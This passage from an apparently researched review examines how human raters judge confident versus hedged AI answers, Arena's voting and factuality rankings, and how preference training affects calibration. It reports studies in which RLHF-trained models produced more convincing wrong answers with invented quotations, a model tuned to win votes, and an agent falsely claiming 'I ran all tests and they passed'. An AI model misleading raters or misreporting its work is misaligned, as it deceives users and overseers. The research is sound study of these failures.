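Commitment is also only loosely related to how confident an answer sounds. In a separate task, 22 readers rated the apparent confidence of 231 answers, and their ratings correlated with the models' reported commitment at just 0.32. The 78 percent is therefore weak evidence about how raters respond to assertive wording. Since both answers in each pair were deceptive, the result also doesn't show how often raters would prefer a committed falsehood to a true answer.

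### Relying on an answer or looking it up

People using an AI system can decline to trust either answer and check for themselves, which most raters are not asked to do. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, built a trivia game around that choice. They showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer itself. Players chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later.

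Players had no answer to judge, so they could go only on the wording. They relied on confident openings and plain statements ("The answer is...") nearly 90 percent of the time each. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time. Readers apparently treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so an answer can sound confident without using any confident phrases.

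In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) used the same kind of task to test whether wording has this effect outside English. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person answered 30 questions in their group's language and 30 in English, with openings that ranged from weak to strong certainty.

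| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly confident openings | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when strongly confident | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The bottom row estimates how often a person would rely on a wrong answer when GPT-4o sounds certain. It assumes people rely on wrong answers as readily as right ones, which is reasonable because they never saw the answers. The error rates come from a separate set of multiple-choice questions and describe a 2024 model, so the differences between languages matter more now than the absolute numbers.

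The English figure in the table's top row is slightly misleading because it averages all three groups. Comparing the same person's choices in two languages is safer. By that measure, French speakers treated confident and hedged wording in French much as they did in English, despite the 11-point difference in the table. Japanese stood out because people relied more on every kind of expression of certainty, including hedges, in Japanese than in English.

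Rathi and colleagues connect this with ordinary usage. Japanese speakers use expressions like "I think" and "maybe" by default, so these phrases carry less warning. GPT-4o did the same, and 59 percent of its expressions of certainty in Japanese were weak. Readers discounted the extra hedging, so it did not protect them. In a test of calibration, a literal translation of a hedge may therefore convey a different probability, and votes pooled across languages mix different readings of the same phrase.

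Readers differ within one language too. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to score the certainty of 10,000 expressions from 0 to 100. They collected 50,000 scores from workers who had passed validation questions, then kept only the 12,762 that were within one standard deviation of the average that careful workers gave for that level of certainty. Some of the rejected scores were plainly careless, such as 100 for a refusal to answer, but researchers still can't assume that a rater will read "probably" as the probability it was meant to convey.

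### Experiments in which hedging helped

The best evidence for hedging comes from experiments that measured what people did with an answer. Zhou and colleagues ran a longer version of their game with points and feedback. For each of 50 questions, players saw a full answer, chose whether to rely on it or look it up, and then learned the result. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Half of the answers were wrong, so always relying on the agent or always looking things up would score zero, and players could score well only by paying attention to the agent's wording.

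In one setting, correct answers were always worded confidently and wrong ones were always hedged. In two others, the researchers broke this pattern five times in the first 20 rounds, with confident errors in one and hedged correct answers in the other. Scores were lower in both. Some of that loss is automatic, because a player who always trusted the wording would score 20 points instead of 25. But after the confident errors, scores also stayed lower in the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again. A few confident errors seem to have left players less able or less willing to use reliable wording afterwards.

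*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) with answers from an AI search system. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made users' own answers more accurate but lowered their confidence in the system's answers and their willingness to act on them. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on users' confidence or willingness to act.

Tao and colleagues cite the same experiment, and one by Xu and colleagues (2025), as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust and satisfaction as well as accuracy. The evidence on trust probably comes from Xu and colleagues' experiment, which Rathi and colleagues describe as finding more trust at medium levels of uncertainty. Moderate hedging may make a system seem more trustworthy even though a hedge on a particular answer makes people doubt that answer.

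To be useful, hedges also have to appear on the answers that are wrong. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided turn by turn whether to accept an AI partner's contribution. The researchers first used the correct answers to add hedges to exactly the turns on which the AI was wrong. Acceptance of those 36 turns fell from 59 to 34 percent. Acceptance of correct turns fell from 79 to 74 percent, which was not a significant difference.

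They then placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which put 29 on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 points for the hedged errors and by 18 for correct turns. With so few turns, neither change was statistically significant, so this doesn't show that the AI's own hedges were useless. But they showed no sign of helping people tell right from wrong, whereas the perfectly placed hedges clearly did help.

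### Why ratings and decisions point different ways

These favourable results show people deciding better or trusting a system more, but none shows readers preferring a hedged answer in a pairwise comparison. In one paper, Zhou and colleagues report that players heeded hedges in the game, but that people who had labelled preference data for training were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. These findings are compatible because a hedge helps someone decide whether to check an answer, while a rater asked which answer is better may see only that one is less definite.

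Personal consequences probably matter a good deal. Players in the game lost a point for trusting a confident error, while raters lose nothing by voting for one, even when the prompt is described as important. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the preference for validating replies grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims on Chatbot Arena, but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data.

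Feedback has a similar role. A player who learns the results of 50 decisions can work out how often the agent is right when it says "I'm certain", but a rater who sees one pair and moves on can't, and the voting data doesn't show it either. Even perfectly informed raters would show some of the preference for confidence, as in the earlier example with Brier scores.

Wording explains some of the remaining differences in results. First-person hedges changed behaviour where impersonal ones did not, and Japanese hedges had less effect than English ones. The cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment sounded defensive and unfamiliar with the topic throughout, whereas a well-calibrated answer would hedge only the uncertain claims.

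How far expertise protects raters from assertive wording remains an open question. Hosking and colleagues checked answers carefully and found many errors that crowdworkers had missed, but they differed from the crowdworkers in time and motivation as well as knowledge. Sharma and colleagues deliberately chose non-experts and gave them no means of checking the answers. Neither experiment had specialists and non-specialists judge the same confident and hedged answers under the same conditions.

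## Votes on public comparison sites checked against the facts

The experiments on confident and hedged answers used small groups of raters, mostly with prompts researchers had chosen. Public comparison sites collect millions of votes from people asking their own questions. These votes have no reference labels, but since 2025 researchers and the best-known site, Arena, have begun checking the answers against web pages.

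### How Arena collects votes

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, grew out of a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *LMArena is now Arena*, and is now a company. It reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

The site still hides the two models' names until the user has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the rankings. Votes from a separate mode, in which users pick the two models themselves, do not count either. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking.

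Arena's *How It Works* tells users to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Someone who wants a joke or a draft email can follow that instruction without considering accuracy, and someone who wants a fact may still care more about a clear explanation than an accurate one.

Voters write their own prompts, so they know what they meant, which helps them judge whether an answer is useful. It may not help them judge whether the answer is true, because people often ask a question when they don't know the answer, and so are less able to notice an error. Other voters come to test the models. One, in a Hacker News discussion of the site, described asking about niche subjects they knew perfectly well, where mistakes are easy to spot. The vote data doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of voter.

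Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists a filter for very common prompts, which removes about 10 percent of votes, and one for prompts that try to make a model reveal its name, which affects less than 4 percent. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. These filters make the votes a cleaner record of preference, but they keep votes from careful users who sincerely prefer a false answer.

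### Taking style out of the score

Arena's main correction to the scores themselves is "style control". The research group that then ran the site introduced it in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote from the gap between two models' scores, and style control adds terms for differences between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

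Each z measures how much more of some feature answer A has than answer B, and each γ measures how strongly that feature sways votes. LMSYS estimated the γ values and the model scores together from the same votes, using four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. It divided each difference by the two answers' total, so that 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count for more when the answers are short. The gap between 500 and 520 tokens becomes 0.02, and the gap between 20 and 40 becomes 0.33. It then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable.

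Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, while those of the other three features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual in such rescaling, then between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins 56 percent of the time. A model that won 60 percent of its votes with answers one unit longer would be credited with only about 54 percent. When the formula included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

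Style control doesn't account for whether an answer is true, so it makes no correction for a short false answer in plain text. It also subtracts the usual effect of length even when the extra length is correct and useful detail. LMSYS acknowledges that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and tone to the formula. An AI model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Neutral answers, which the model's instructions described as calm, factual and straightforward, lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Tone here differs from assertiveness, since a calm answer can be certain or hedged. A count of hedging phrases could be added to the formula in the same way, but neither analysis included one.

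The same method can correct for biases unrelated to writing. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from single-model chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. Other sites have also adopted style control, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

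### Citations that do not support the claim

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, used such terms to study something closer to truthfulness. Search Arena is a section of the site for models that search the web and cite what they find. Between March and May 2025, it collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

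For about 800 of the conversations, the researchers had an AI model split each answer into claims and classify each claim as supported by, contradicted by or unrelated to the web page cited for it. They then included the number of claims of each kind in the Bradley–Terry formula. The last column of the table again assumes that one unit is one standard deviation.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one unit more, models equal |
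|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims their citation supports | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 57% |
| Claims their citation contradicts | not significant | – |

On Search Arena, irrelevant citations were correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Anthropic's crowdworkers similarly often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work in 2022. The links on Search Arena did work, and users could have opened them.

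Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. They did not compare versions of the same answer with good and bad citations, so users may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations because those answers also contained more information. The labels describe how well a claim matches its source, which is only part of truthfulness, because a true claim can have an irrelevant citation and a page that supports a claim can be wrong. The analysis found no effect for contradicted claims, but there may have been too few of them to measure one.

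The kind of source also mattered. After allowing for the number of citations, answers that cited social media did slightly better and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for news, in which case the users showed good judgement.

To check that users were not voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The experts also chose the better answer without reference labels, and Miroyan and colleagues explicitly do not treat the winning answer as the correct one. The agreement is evidence that users paid some attention to what they read, but it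 does not show how much of that attention went to accuracy.

A side experiment gives better evidence that votes carry some information about truth. The researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ordinary text site in two versions, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well over 544 votes, but users preferred the one with search on requests to look up a fact (p = 0.012). Search greatly improves Gemini models' accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, so users were favouring the version more likely to be right. The result is fragile, because lookups were one of several categories and the p-value is probably one-sided, like those published for the overall totals. A two-sided value would be about 0.024. Users may also have been responding to how precise an answer looked, without knowing whether its dates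 and figures were correct.

Ranking the models by votes still gave a very different order from ranking them by accuracy. Ten search models scored between 89 and 93 percent on SimpleQA, while their win rates ranged from 29 to 67 percent. GPT-4o mini with search answered 91.2 percent of the questions correctly and won 29.3 percent of its votes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent correctly and won 66.7 percent. On users' own factual and information-gathering requests, their win rates were similar, at 30 and 68 percent. The rank correlation between votes and accuracy was 0.42, but this is weak evidence because, with 500 questions per model, most of the differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. The models were about equally accurate on short factual questions, and users preferred some over others for other reasons.

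Voters seem to judge answers partly by how much they cover. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and Thakur (2025) broke Search Arena answers into individual facts, or "nuggets", and found that scores based on these facts correlated strongly with votes. An answer can deserve to win because it covers more of the relevant facts and still contain more errors than its rival.

### Arena's factuality ranking

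In July 2026, Arena began to measure errors directly. Arena's *Factuality in the Arena* (2026) describes an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. The default ranking doesn't use the fact-checking. The method has five steps.

1. Arena draws a random sample of comparisons, which it calls battles.
2. A program extracts the individual claims in each answer and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. The US president's age qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job does not.
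3. AI search agents look for evidence and give each claim a probability of being true. Arena calibrates these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.
4. The program averages the probabilities for each answer, giving m_A and m_B, and turns the gap between them into a "soft" outcome between 0 and 1. A value near 1 is a clear win for A, and 0.5 is a tie:

   f = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m_A − m_B) / T))

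The constant T sets how large a gap is needed for a clear win.
5. A single Bradley–Terry fit then finds the scores that best explain both the votes and the soft outcomes. It minimises (1 − w) times the error in predicting votes plus w times the error in predicting soft outcomes, with a small penalty on extreme scores. The factuality weight w defaults to 25 percent.

Arena has checked more than 2 million claims this way, about 1.3 million from 130,000 battles on the text site and 700,000 from 40,000 battles on the search site. It found 87 percent of the text claims and 89 percent of the search claims to be true. Answers averaged five claims on the text site and nearly ten on the search site. A typical search answer therefore contained about one false claim, and a user comparing two search answers would have had to find about two errors among nearly twenty claims.

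In about a quarter of text battles, neither answer made a checkable claim, and in others only one did. Arena has a separate rule for each of these cases.

| Checkable claims | Effect on the factuality part |
|---|---|
| Both answers make some | Soft outcome from the formula |
| One answer makes some, true on the whole | Tie |
| One answer makes some, false on the whole | The answer that made them loses |
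| Neither answer makes any | Battle left out, though its vote still counts |

An answer of "I don't know" therefore never loses on factuality. On factuality alone, a model that is likely to be less accurate than its rival scores best by abstaining, and only the votes discourage it from abstaining every time. The default weight is just large enough to change the winner in the earlier example of uninformed raters, who chose a certain falsehood over "I don't know" 63 percent of the time. The falsehood scores 0 on factuality, so its combined result is 0.75 × 0.63 = 0.47, just under half. It would win if it received more than two-thirds of the votes.

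Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality across models, and it describes the two signals as largely independent. Most models near the top on votes dropped as factuality was given more weight. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models mostly held steady or gained, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell. Preference scores rose over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's factuality also improved steadily.

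The correlation may be weak because users ignore errors or fail to see them. The leading models may also be so close in accuracy that even attentive voters would separate them on other qualities, as on SimpleQA. A correlation across models can't show how often users chose the more accurate of two answers. Arena could calculate this directly, because it has both a vote and a fact-check for many thousands of battles, but its announcement includes only the comparison between models.

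### One battle in numbers

Suppose a user asks how the United States elects its president. Answer A is long and confident, and makes ten checkable claims. The search agents assign a probability of 0.95 to nine of them and 0.05 to the claim that a candidate needs 250 electoral votes, so A's average is 0.86. Answer B is shorter and makes four claims, each with a probability of 0.95, so its average is 0.95. The gap, A minus B, is −0.09.

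Arena's announcement doesn't give a value for T, but says that Arena chose it so that soft outcomes vary as much as votes do. Votes are mostly clear wins and losses, so T is probably small enough to push most soft outcomes towards 0 or 1. With T at 0.05,

f = 1 / (1 + exp(0.09 / 0.05)) = 0.14

and answer A clearly loses on factuality. (With T at 0.2, f would be 0.39, which is closer to a tie.)

Now suppose the user missed the error and voted for A. If the battle counts equally in both parts of the fit, it has the same effect as a single result of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.79 for A. The error reduces A's credit by about a fifth, but A still comes out well ahead. At the default weight, the winner of any vote does, because its combined result can't fall below 0.75.

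Errors matter more when they add up over many battles with divided votes. A model that wins 60 percent of votes but averages 0.14 on factuality has a combined score of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.485, so it falls behind a rival it beats on votes alone.

### What the factuality score leaves out

The average gives every claim equal weight. In the example, the number of electoral votes may be the one fact the user needed, but an error about the year in which some state joined the Union would lower answer A's average just as much. Adding true claims can also raise the average without correcting any errors. If A included ten more true claims, each with a probability of 0.95, its average would rise to 0.905 and its soft outcome would rise from 0.14 to 0.29.

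The formula doesn't account for hedging either. Suppose A had said, "I think it is 250, but I am not sure." If the program extracts this as an ordinary claim, A still loses. If it drops the statement as ambiguous, A's average rises to 0.95 and the two answers tie. Arena says this part of the ranking is meant to capture the harm of confident misstatements, but none of the steps it describes records how confident a statement sounds.

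For the same reason, the ranking cannot measure calibration. The two models in the earlier example, which make identical claims but state 95 percent and 70 percent confidence, would get identical factuality scores. The probabilities Arena calls calibrated are the fact-checker's and do not take into account the ranked models' stated confidence.

The fact-checker also makes mistakes. If 87 percent of claims are true, and the checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of the true claims and accepts 20 percent of the false ones, then nearly 30 percent of the claims it marks false are actually true. These error rates are invented, because Arena's announcement gives no real ones. Mistakes that fell evenly on all models would mainly blur the differences between them. Mistakes that favoured one company's models would be more serious, and could arise, for example, if the checker made the same factual errors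 as those models. A separate study that Arena published in September 2026 found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than people do. That result concerns preference and may not apply to fact-checking, but it is a reason to test fact-checkers for the same bias.

Some disputes will be about strictness or timing. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the checking "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason for keeping the weight at 25 percent. It also gives the claim that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall as an example of incorrect information, but the tower has been that height since it gained a new antenna in 2022.

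The ranking doesn't cover claims about a model's own actions, because no web page can confirm them. Arena's example is the output "I ran all tests and they passed" from a model that ran nothing. Since October 2026, Arena has looked for such false reports in a separate index, based on 90,000 sessions in which AI agents carried out tasks for users.

### An outside audit and Arena's answers

In *LMArena is a cancer on AI* (2026), Surge AI reviewed 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. It concluded that users skim for about two seconds and reward length, bold text and emojis over accuracy. Surge AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells human ratings and other data to AI developers. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* describes it as a peer of Arena in the evaluation business. Arena has a commercial interest too, because it sells evaluations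 to AI companies and depends on the reputation of its ranking.

Surge AI gave two examples. In one, the winning answer equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the answer is badly wrong, which anyone could have checked with a calculator. In the other, users chose an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. The examples show that false answers sometimes beat true ones, but two cases are little evidence of how often this happens.

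The 52 percent disagreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how Surge AI chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers could see the result and how they treated ties. If every verdict was a choice between A and B, unrelated verdicts would disagree 50 percent of the time, so the votes would contain almost no information about which answer Surge AI thought better. If ties counted as verdicts, chance disagreement would be higher, and the 52 percent would be weaker evidence against the votes. The experts in the Search Arena study disagreed with users on only 32 percent of comparisons, but that figure leaves out ties and comes from a different set of prompts. Surge AI also published no timing data to support the two-second figure.

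Its statement that the site had no quality control was out of date, since Arena had been filtering out arbitrary voters for some months. Arena has since largely agreed with the main point. In its factuality announcement, Arena accepts that checking claims is slow and that votes may not reflect accuracy. It still defends rewarding style, because a chatbot has to communicate well, and says the real worry is that style may hide errors.

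In an earlier dispute, in 2025, critics objected that companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. The Decoder reported that Meta had tested at least 27 versions in the first three months of that year. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes a model look better than it is. Arena replied that the gain is small, about 11 points on its rating scale after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6 percent of votes against the lower-rated model. Arena argued that any larger gain has to come from real improvement in the model.

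That is true only of improvement in whatever the votes reward. Meta had entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which could respond to a request for the time with a list of options, bold text and emojis. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The ordinary version of Maverick did much worse on the same site. Fresh votes correct for luck, but they would not have removed the experimental version's advantage, because new voters tend to like the same things as the old ones.

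## What happens to honesty when models are trained on human preferences

A vote records a choice between the answers two models gave. Comparing a model before and after preference training gives more evidence of what these choices reward. Training should increase qualities that raters value and can recognise, but it doesn't reward those they can't detect.

Training also magnifies small preferences. In the standard form of RLHF, a model earns a reward r for each answer and pays a penalty, of strength β, for departing from its original behaviour. The best policy under those terms multiplies the original odds of giving answer A instead of answer B by

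exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. If raters choose a plain answer over a hedged one 53 percent of the time, the gap on the Bradley–Terry scale is 0.12. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training would then give the plain one 77 percent of the time with β at 0.1, and 92 percent with β at 0.05.

But a change after training doesn't always show what raters like. The reward model may have predicted their choices inaccurately, or the model being trained may have lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The second problem affects the best-known experiment on the subject.

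### Higher approval without higher accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then picked an answer and argued for it. In the other, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests (34 on average).

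For the reading task, the researchers trained the model separately against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on 38,716 pairwise votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Since people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

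Raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that each answer was right, and a rating above 50 percent counted as approval.

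| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column, the false positive rate, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase. Reduced effort can't explain it either, because readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

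Raters withheld approval from 53 percent of the model's wrong answers before it was trained on Arena votes, and from 30 percent afterwards. So d, the chance that a rater notices an error, also depends on how the developer trained the model, and a value measured on one model may be too high for its successor.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or relied on irrelevant invented quotations. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its inventions more plausible, such as made-up statistics on the economic benefits of open-access journals. Its programs became harder to read. In one case, a rater accepted a program from the trained model that passed 27 percent of the full set of tests. The original model's attempt passed 58 percent, but it was clearer, and raters could easily find the error.

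Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then rose, and the false positive rate increased much less, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the problem.

These results are less direct evidence about pairwise comparison than they may seem. Raters judged one answer at a time, with no rival answer to expose a weak argument. Only the Arena reward came from pairwise votes, and the programming reward used no human judgements.

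### The missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code behind the experiment. During training on the reading task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens before the model saw it. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models received no story at all. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little except a more persuasive argument. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

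They then fixed the version that used a general reward model, the kind trained on Arena votes. They gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 (which can read longer texts) and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original experiment. This is decent evidence that a reward model built on human preferences can steer a model towards the truth when it has the material to check an answer.

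Chandna and colleagues attribute the original divergence between reward and accuracy entirely to the missing text, but the change of model or prompts must have mattered too. When they cut the stories again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They also didn't repeat the human study, so their results don't show whether the repaired model's wrong answers, still 28 percent of the total, became more convincing.

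The programming task had a milder form of this issue, because about a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's 384-token limit. In the December 2025 version of their critique, Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They had withheld the stories from the reward models because people short of time can't check a long text either, and they said that widely used training software commonly cuts text. They had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Their reason for withholding the stories is partly convincing, since a reward model without the story resembles the rater with a partial view whom Lang and colleagues analysed. But it doesn't explain why the model in training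 couldn't read the story. The original paper had also presented its method as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

The critique does not undermine the measurements showing that raters approved more wrong answers after training. A developer who tracked only approval would have reported progress where there was none. But the reading results no longer support the broader claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is sounder, but it comes from ten raters, has a p-value of 0.049, and relies on a reward that only imitated human checking.

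It is also unclear whether the trained models were dishonest in the sense of asserting things they believed were false. A model shown a tenth of a story usually has no basis for a belief about the answer. But inventing a quotation to support a guess makes the guess look better supported than it is, which is closer to a failure of calibration.

### Calibration before and after training

Researchers measure a model's confidence from either the probability it assigns internally to an answer or the confidence it states in its reply. They usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similarly confident answers, weighted by group size.

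*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) used internal probabilities to test the calibration of assistants trained by Bai and colleagues' method. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their internal scores by a constant "temperature" of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. On a question with two options, this lowers a probability of 95 percent to 76 percent, and 99 percent to 86 percent, without changing which answer ranks higher. Training had evidently exaggerated the models' certainty but preserved much of their information about which answers were doubtful. Users don't see these probabilities, so the correction helps them only if the model's wording reflects it.

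GPT-4 also became less well calibrated after RLHF, though its knowledge barely changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exams of 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that calibration became poor and calls this the first observation of the problem.

It is less clear how much of the damage comes from training on human preferences. Developers usually train a model on example answers first, a stage called instruction tuning, and then on preferences. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured the two stages separately and found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly, while RLHF afterwards made little difference. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the phrasing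 of a question than the original, but that comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

*Restoring Calibration* examined the effect of preferences more directly, by studying models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and no separate reward model. The models became significantly overconfident, tending to concentrate their probability on one option whether or not it was right. A further round of fine-tuning restored much of their calibration.

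The evidence on stated confidence is less consistent. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and concluded that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration. But across two models, six sets of questions and two ways of prompting, calibration error rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13.

Some of the improvements in calibration came from more accurate answers, not lower confidence. On a set of school mathematics problems that Llama 3 answered with step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent after RLHF, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That sum barely changed, from 98.5 percent before RLHF to 99.6 percent after.

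A recent overview, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), still concludes that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. It also reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it, a cause of poor calibration that has little to do with raters' preferences.

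### How a penalty for hedging enters the reward

Better evidence about raters comes from the wording of the answers they chose. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. The original models, and a GPT-3 version trained only on example answers, hedged more often than they expressed certainty. The versions trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than they hedged.

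The researchers then searched four collections of preference data for hedges and expressions of certainty. Hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of the chosen answers and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly rarer in chosen answers, at 2.72 percent against 2.95. Raters therefore preferred plain statements to explicit certainty, though the players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game trusted the two about equally.

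The penalty for hedging is small. These rates imply that about 47 percent of the hedged answers were the preferred answer in their pair, close to the 53-to-47 split in the example of how training magnifies a preference. Hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, since these comparisons didn't vary the wording while keeping the content fixed, as a controlled experiment on assertiveness would.

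A reward model trained on these collections penalised hedges much more heavily. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain opening would beat a hedged one more than 99 percent of the time. The test used only openings such as "I think it's", without the answers, so the scores may exaggerate the penalty on complete replies.

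Leng and colleagues attached a random confidence rating, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to complete answers from a standard set of comparisons. The table shows how often the reward model ArmoRM favoured each option.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Better answer against worse answer, no ratings | Better answer favoured in 92% |
| Better answer rated low, worse answer rated high | Better answer favoured in 41% |
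| The same better answer, rated high and low | High rating favoured in 97% |
| The same worse answer, rated high and low | High rating favoured in 87% |

A high rating on a good answer may be appropriate, so the last row is the most informative. A second model, trained with DPO, showed the same tendency more weakly, favouring the high rating on worse answers 59 percent of the time. As Leng and colleagues point out, preference data rarely contain explicit ratings of this kind. The reward model must have extended something it learned from other wording, so its 87 percent can't be taken as a measure of what the raters who supplied its training data preferred.

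Their remedy was to train the reward model to favour high confidence ratings on answers that raters had chosen and low ones on answers they had rejected. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this lowered calibration error in 23 of 24 comparisons, but stated confidence became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in only 13. The remedy seems to have lowered the models' confidence in general without reliably lowering it more on wrong answers. This is unsurprising, because the method uses the raters' choice as a stand-in for correctness.

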